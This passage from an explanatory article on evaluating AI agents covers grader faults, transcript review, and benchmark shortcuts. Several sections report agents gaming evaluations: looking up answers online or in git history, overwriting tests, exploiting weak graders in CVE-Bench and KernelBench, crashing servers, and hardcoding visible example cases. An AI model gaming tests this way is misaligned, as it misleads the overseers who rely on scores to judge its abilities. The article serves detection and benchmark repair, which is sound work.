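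METR has had similar trouble with HCAST, its collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in which METR removed 15 tasks from its test suite and updated 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring code had errors. GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, rose from 138 to 214 minutes, but METR also added 73 tasks, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from repairs.

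### Attempts that never reach the grader

Even a sound task with a correct grader gives a wrong score if the grader never runs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this problem on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard hosted at Princeton University. HAL had run nine models on tau-bench Airline with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for that benchmark, and Generalist, meant for many. Liu looked at the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. These results made the general-purpose scaffold appear much less accurate.

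The difference came from how conversations ended. The tau-bench grader runs only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist sent one closing message and exited, so unless it had already transferred the customer to a human, the attempt was graded only if the customer replied with the stop signal. The customer usually didn't, and the harness recorded a failure without running the grader. As a result, only 51% of Generalist attempts were graded, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling attempts. The ungraded attempts typically ended after nine actions, far below any limit.

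Liu graded the missing attempts without running any agent, by replaying the saved actions in the benchmark's environment and applying the benchmark's own grading rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's hardly changed, so the two, which had been 13 points apart, were tied.

Most of the increase came from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. An attempt at one of these tasks passes if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass too. The comparison is still fair because Tool-Calling attempts were scored the same way, but these passes are weak evidence of ability. Tasks that require a change to the database provide stronger evidence. Generalist's accuracy on them rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passed attempts included the required change.

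The results also differed between models, despite the overall tie. Generalist still did worse with seven of the nine models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.60 with Generalist and 0.49 with Tool-Calling. Many of the remaining gaps could be luck, because each model had only 40 to 82 Generalist attempts.

Liu recommends publishing the graded fraction, the share of attempts that reached the grader, next to every score. Readers would have spotted the problem immediately if the score had been reported as "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". But an evaluator can't correct the score by dividing it by the graded fraction. That would give about 0.59, well above the 0.43 that Liu found, because the ungraded attempts were less successful than the graded ones.

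### Errors that leave a believable score

An expected range would probably not have exposed this fault. BenchPress's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so one centred on 43 would run from about 30 to 57, with the published score at its lower edge. A range based on other models' Generalist scores would itself have been too low, because the fault lowered every model's score by between 7 and 20 points.

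Liu found a similar problem in HAL's cost figures. In 70 of 134 runs, the software counted each model call twice. HAL listed one run at $149.98, but it actually cost $74.99. Either figure is plausible for 50 airline tasks.

Another of Liu's cases would be hard to miss, because the reported scores were 59 to 82 points too low. The successor benchmark, tau2-bench, has a command that regrades saved attempts with newer code. In one group of telecom tasks, the agent works alone, without a simulated customer, and the command identified these attempts by the name of one particular agent. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer-side tools that agent had used. Every replayed call to those tools failed, but the command only printed warnings and still reported scores.

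Liu counts this as a silent error because the command still printed a normal-looking score. But one score fell from 0.99 to 0.17, and anyone who compared it with the original or with an expected range would have noticed. A range check is good at catching a drop that large, but not a 13-point drop. Evaluators should therefore add the few lines of code needed to check the graded fraction for every score, including those that look normal.

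### Which transcripts to read first

A benchmark can produce thousands of transcripts, so the evaluator has to choose which to read. When a new model scores below its expected range, its failures on easy tasks are the best ones to read first. If several weaker models pass a task and the new model fails it in every attempt, lack of ability is a less likely explanation than it would be on a hard task.

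Tasks that every model fails often contain flaws, but they are less useful for explaining why one model did worse than expected, because they also lower the older models' scores and therefore the expected range. They matter more for estimating the highest possible score. METR's figures for GPT-5 suggest that some of these tasks may be too hard rather than flawed.

Tasks that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones are worth checking for flaws, because stronger models should do better. Kirgis and colleagues used this pattern to find flawed tasks in tau-bench. The pattern is informative only with several attempts per model, because with one attempt each, luck will produce many such reversals.

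If the evaluator has tried several wordings, the closest comparison comes from tasks that pass with one wording and fail with another, because the model, task and grader are the same. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading attempts that ended near a limit or produced tool errors. To cover more transcripts, they suggest reading only the beginning and end of some.

Choosing transcripts this way helps the evaluator find a fault, but measuring how common the fault is requires a random sample of failures. If 20 randomly chosen failures show no sign of a particular fault, the fault could still affect up to about 14% of all failures, at 95% confidence.

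Before reading the record, the evaluator should also check that it shows only the agent's actions. In 68% of the 2,334 HAL records that Liu examined, the list of the agent's actions also included actions by the grader, which had replayed the correct solution in the same environment. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools but the list showed the complete correct sequence, so a reader could easily have concluded that the grader was rejecting correct work.

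### Why the invented model scored 34.5

In the invented example, the new model averaged 34.5 on benchmark B with the original instruction to "give your final answer", and 51 when "submit" replaced "give". The evaluator starts with tasks that the agent passed more often with "submit" and compares transcripts from the two wordings. The agent does much the same work in both and often reaches the same answer. With "submit", it then calls the submit tool, but with "give" it often states the answer in its last message and stops. The harness grades only answers sent through the submit tool and records everything else as a failure.

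The evaluator counts these cases in all four runs of each wording and grades the unsubmitted answers by hand.

| | "Give" (original) | "Submit" |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 400 |
| Passed | 138 | 204 |
| Answer stated but not submitted | 124 | 4 |
| Unsubmitted answers that are correct | 62 | 2 |
| Score with those answers included | 50.0 | 51.5 |

The missing submissions account for almost all of the difference between the wordings. The other two paraphrases, which also say "give", show the same pattern. Repeat runs could not reveal the problem because the agent left out the submission in roughly three out of ten attempts in each run.

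The original wording put the new model at a serious disadvantage but hardly affected the older models' scores. Model 3, for example, submitted an answer in 98 of 100 attempts in its saved run, so its score of 46 could rise by at most 2 points.

Changing the instruction to "submit" would solve the problem for this model, but another model might still forget. The evaluator instead changes the harness to remind an agent once to use the tool if it stops without submitting. Four new runs with the original instruction then score 48, 53, 49 and 51, an average of about 50.

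Counting an answer given in the last message fits Benchmark B, which is meant to test whether an agent can solve the tasks. The original instruction also never said that such an answer would not count. Some readers may still think that an agent should fail if it forgets to use the submit tool, which would be reasonable if the benchmark were meant to test whether an agent follows a procedure. The evaluator should publish both averages and describe the change to the harness, so that those readers can use 34.5.

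The new average also matches the score of about 50 predicted from the older models' results, but some of the attempts marked as passes may be wrong too. An evaluator who stops checking as soon as a low score rises to the predicted value will have looked only for faults that lower scores.

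## Why might a score stay too high after repeat runs and rewording?

Some tasks contain a shortcut that lets an agent pass without doing the intended work. For example, if the fix for a bug is already in the project's files, the agent can find it in every run, however the prompt is worded, so neither check lowers the score.

How much a shortcut inflates a score depends on which agents can use it. Suppose an agent passes a share *h* of the tasks by a shortcut and honestly solves a share *a* of the others. Its score is

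$$\text{score}=h+(1-h)\,a.$$

If *h* is 30%, an agent that solves 10% of the other tasks scores 37%, and one that solves 90% of them scores 93%. If the tasks with shortcuts are otherwise no harder than the rest, the shortcut adds 27 points to the weak agent's score and only 3 to the strong agent's. A shortcut that takes skill to find can instead add more to the strong agent's score, because weak agents don't find it.

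### Answers online or in memory

Many benchmarks are public, so an agent with internet access may find the answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search transcripts from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. They identified eight cases in which an agent had found the stored answer online, either in a research paper or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI also caught models looking up answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face.

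A model may also have seen the answers during training. Blocking internet access doesn't prevent this, and the transcript may show only a quick, confident solution. Tasks written after the model's release rule out this leak, but the agent could still look up their answers during the test.

### Solutions left within reach

Coding benchmarks often reuse old bugs, and a project's git history (its record of every change) may include the later fix, where an agent can find it. Answers also leak by accident. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that CAISI hadn't meant to expose.

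The scaffold can contain answers too. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues also ran tau-bench Airline with a scaffold from the benchmark's official code, which shows the model worked examples. When they analyzed the transcripts, they found that the examples included tasks from the test itself, so they withdrew all the results from that scaffold.

The scores alone might not have exposed this leak. Liu gives results for nine models that ran with both Tool-Calling and the withdrawn scaffold, which contained the leaked examples. Five scored higher with the withdrawn scaffold, including GPT-4.1 by 22 points, but four scored lower, including DeepSeek V3 by 16 points. The scaffolds differ in other ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the leak, but they show that leaked answers don't always produce a surprisingly high score.

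### CAISI's search of its own transcripts

CAISI had three language models review each transcript to find out how often agents had cheated in its past tests. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that the reviewers received a list of known forms of cheating for each benchmark, examples of what did and didn't count, and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had led to a pass.

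| Benchmark | What the agents did | Successful cases | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found flags or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without a general fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Disrupted the server without using the intended vulnerability | At least five models | 4.8% |

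NIST describes the shares as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases, and the shares are averages over several models. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model had one attempt per task, the five cases added 1 point to o4-mini's score and nothing to the others'. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, has so few tasks that a single loophole can raise a score by almost 7 points.

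Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restored the originals before grading. An evaluator who finds an attempt in a transcript still has to check whether it affected the grade.

These results come from older models, and some recent figures are far higher. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing transcripts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They counted a task as exploited if any passing attempt deliberately used a shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of exploited tasks rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1.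 It was zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the shortcuts involved the git history. The models didn't all have the same access to that history or to the internet, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by honesty.

An evaluator can't correct a score by subtracting every exploited pass. Fable 5.1 didn't pass 13 of the 49 tasks in Luo and colleagues' Fable 5 comparison, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those. But Fable 5.1 passed the other 24 tasks that Fable 5 had exploited, at least 20 of them with no confirmed exploit, so Fable 5 might have been able to solve some of these honestly too.

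### Graders that accept wrong work

An agent can also get credit for bad work without finding any hidden answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist with two main criteria. The first is that an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the second is that a pass should mean the agent solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed, seven had problems with the first criterion and seven with the second.

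In KernelBench, models write programs for graphics chips, and the grader runs each program on random inputs and compares its output with the correct one. The grader varied the numbers in those inputs but not their size or their layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from an earlier project and found that the grader overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The agent could list and overwrite the files without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs. The 100% is a score the harness allowed, not one observed from agents, whereas the 31 points on KernelBench come from real AI-written programs.

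Smaller errors can change rankings when scores are close together. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect patches. They report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader only checked for the command SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by inserting the word anywhere, even if the database never paused. This fault had inflated performance by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but agents could contact that server themselves. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this test in every trial, and success rates fell by 10% when they closed the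 gap. In CAISI's own version of the benchmark, GPT-4o exploited a different loophole by sending a server endless random data until it went offline.

### Tuning to the visible tasks

A developer can raise a score by adjusting an agent until it does well on a benchmark's public tasks, but the gains may not carry over to other tasks. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents that build or improve other agents. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent starts with a written requirement and two example cases, on which it can try its new agent and get feedback. The researchers then run the finished agent on six hidden cases. Of 50 finished agents, 11 scored at least 90 on the example cases, but those 11 averaged only 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of them had the two example cases written into its code.

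Overfitting to the examples explains only part of this gap. The hidden cases deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the visible ones leave out, so an agent could fail them because it lacked a feature. Many of the new agents also crashed or ran out of time.

Five other tasks give a fairer comparison, because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agents tried to improve an agent that already worked. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added rules that recognised the visible task types by keyword. The modified agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones. Repeat runs of the visible cases would probably have confirmed most of the 59.4-point gain.

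### Testing for a shortcut

An evaluator can use five tests to distinguish ability from a shortcut.

| Test | Result that supports real capability | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | It passes almost no tasks | The grader may reject empty work but accept bad work |
| Give the grader wrong answers | It rejects them all | Agents' mistakes may be harder to spot |
| Remove the suspected source and rerun | The score hardly changes | Another route to the answer may remain |
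| Run newly written tasks | The model does as well as before relative to older models | The new tasks may need different skills |
| Read unusually short successes | The agent works out the answer | A remembered answer can look like an efficient solution |

**A do-nothing agent** is the cheapest test because it needs no model. On tau-bench Airline, Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. The evaluator can report the score on the tasks that the do-nothing agent fails. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, since an agent that gives in to the customer fails the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes.

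**Wrong answers** test a grader best when they are nearly right. For example, KernelBench's grader might reject random code but accept a program that works for only one size of input. Even if a grader rejects all 60 realistic wrong answers in a test, it could still accept up to about 5% of such answers, at 95% confidence. For coding tasks, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding hidden tests that check different values from those the agent can see.

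**Removing a suspected source of answers** can also stop honest work. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but lets agents in cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites. If a score drops when the evaluator cuts off the internet, the agent may have lost its source of answers or a package it needed. Testing a second model that never looked up answers can help separate these explanations. If its score drops by a similar amount, the change probably blocked honest work.

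If the score doesn't drop, the evaluator should still read the new passes. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that stopped the original exploit but left the same information available by another route. They therefore replay the exploit, check that the reference solution still passes, run the agent again and review any new passes. After their final repairs, no attempt reached the protected information, and they judged every new pass legitimate, but they had only three case studies.

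**New tasks** are the best check for remembered answers, because an evaluator can't delete the answers from a model. To check whether the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, the evaluator runs older models on both sets. In the invented example, the new model scored 50 on benchmark B after the change to the harness, and model 3 scored 46. Suppose they score 42 and 39 on 100 new tasks. Both scores fell by a similar amount, so the new tasks are probably harder. The scores could also have fallen because both models saw the old tasks in training, so at least one comparison model should be older than the benchmark.

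If model 3 had stayed at 46, the new model would have lost 8 points relative to it. That drop would be suspicious but not conclusive. With four runs of each model, the gap between them has a standard error of about 3.5 points on each set of tasks, so the change in the gap has a standard error of about 5 points. Only a relative drop of about 10 points or more would be clear evidence of a problem.

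A difference between scores on old and new tasks, or on public and private ones, can be hard to interpret. For example, about 15% of METR's tasks are public. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of a March 2026 METR note, reports that leaving them out lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40% but barely changes most other models' results. The drop comes from the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 may have benefited from the tasks being public, or it may just be good at that kind of work. Testing it on new, private research tasks could help show which explanation is right.

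**Unusually short successes** can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a book chapter. It read the file and stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave it full credit. A short success can also be legitimate, because a strong agent may see the solution at once. If the evaluator suspects that the agent remembered the answer, they can change a number or a condition so that the old answer is wrong. An agent that can do the task should give the new answer.

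### Is finding a shortcut a capability?

Some people object that an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has shown a real ability, and that evaluators shouldn't dictate its methods. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* includes a disputed case from CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight each other. The agent had to write one strong program. It noticed that the grader ran 100 rounds against the same opponent and let programs keep a memory between rounds, so it wrote a program that tried two stock strategies, recorded which won more often, and then used that one. The paper treats this as exploiting the test, but it could also be seen as good engineering.

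Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if conditions changed slightly. An agent that copies a fix from a project's later history can't copy one for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. CAISI adds that rewarding shortcuts is unfair to models that keep to the intent of the instructions. It doesn't try to decide whether a model knew it was cheating, because looking up the answer makes the score a worse predictor either way.

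This reply is convincing when the shortcut won't exist in real use, which depends on the job. For example, CAISI lets agents download a vulnerable program's source code because human security researchers do so too. A real attacker who wants to take a server offline may not care which flaw does it, so GPT-4o's method fails as a test of one specific vulnerability but is still relevant to assessing danger.

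Counting attempts that involved cheating as successes can greatly raise a score. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to a July 2026 report in eWeek. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Evaluators should publish both results and identify the attempts that account for the difference. The lower result is a better guide to how the agent would perform on work where no shortcut exists, though it may be too low if the agent could have solved some of those tasks without cheating.
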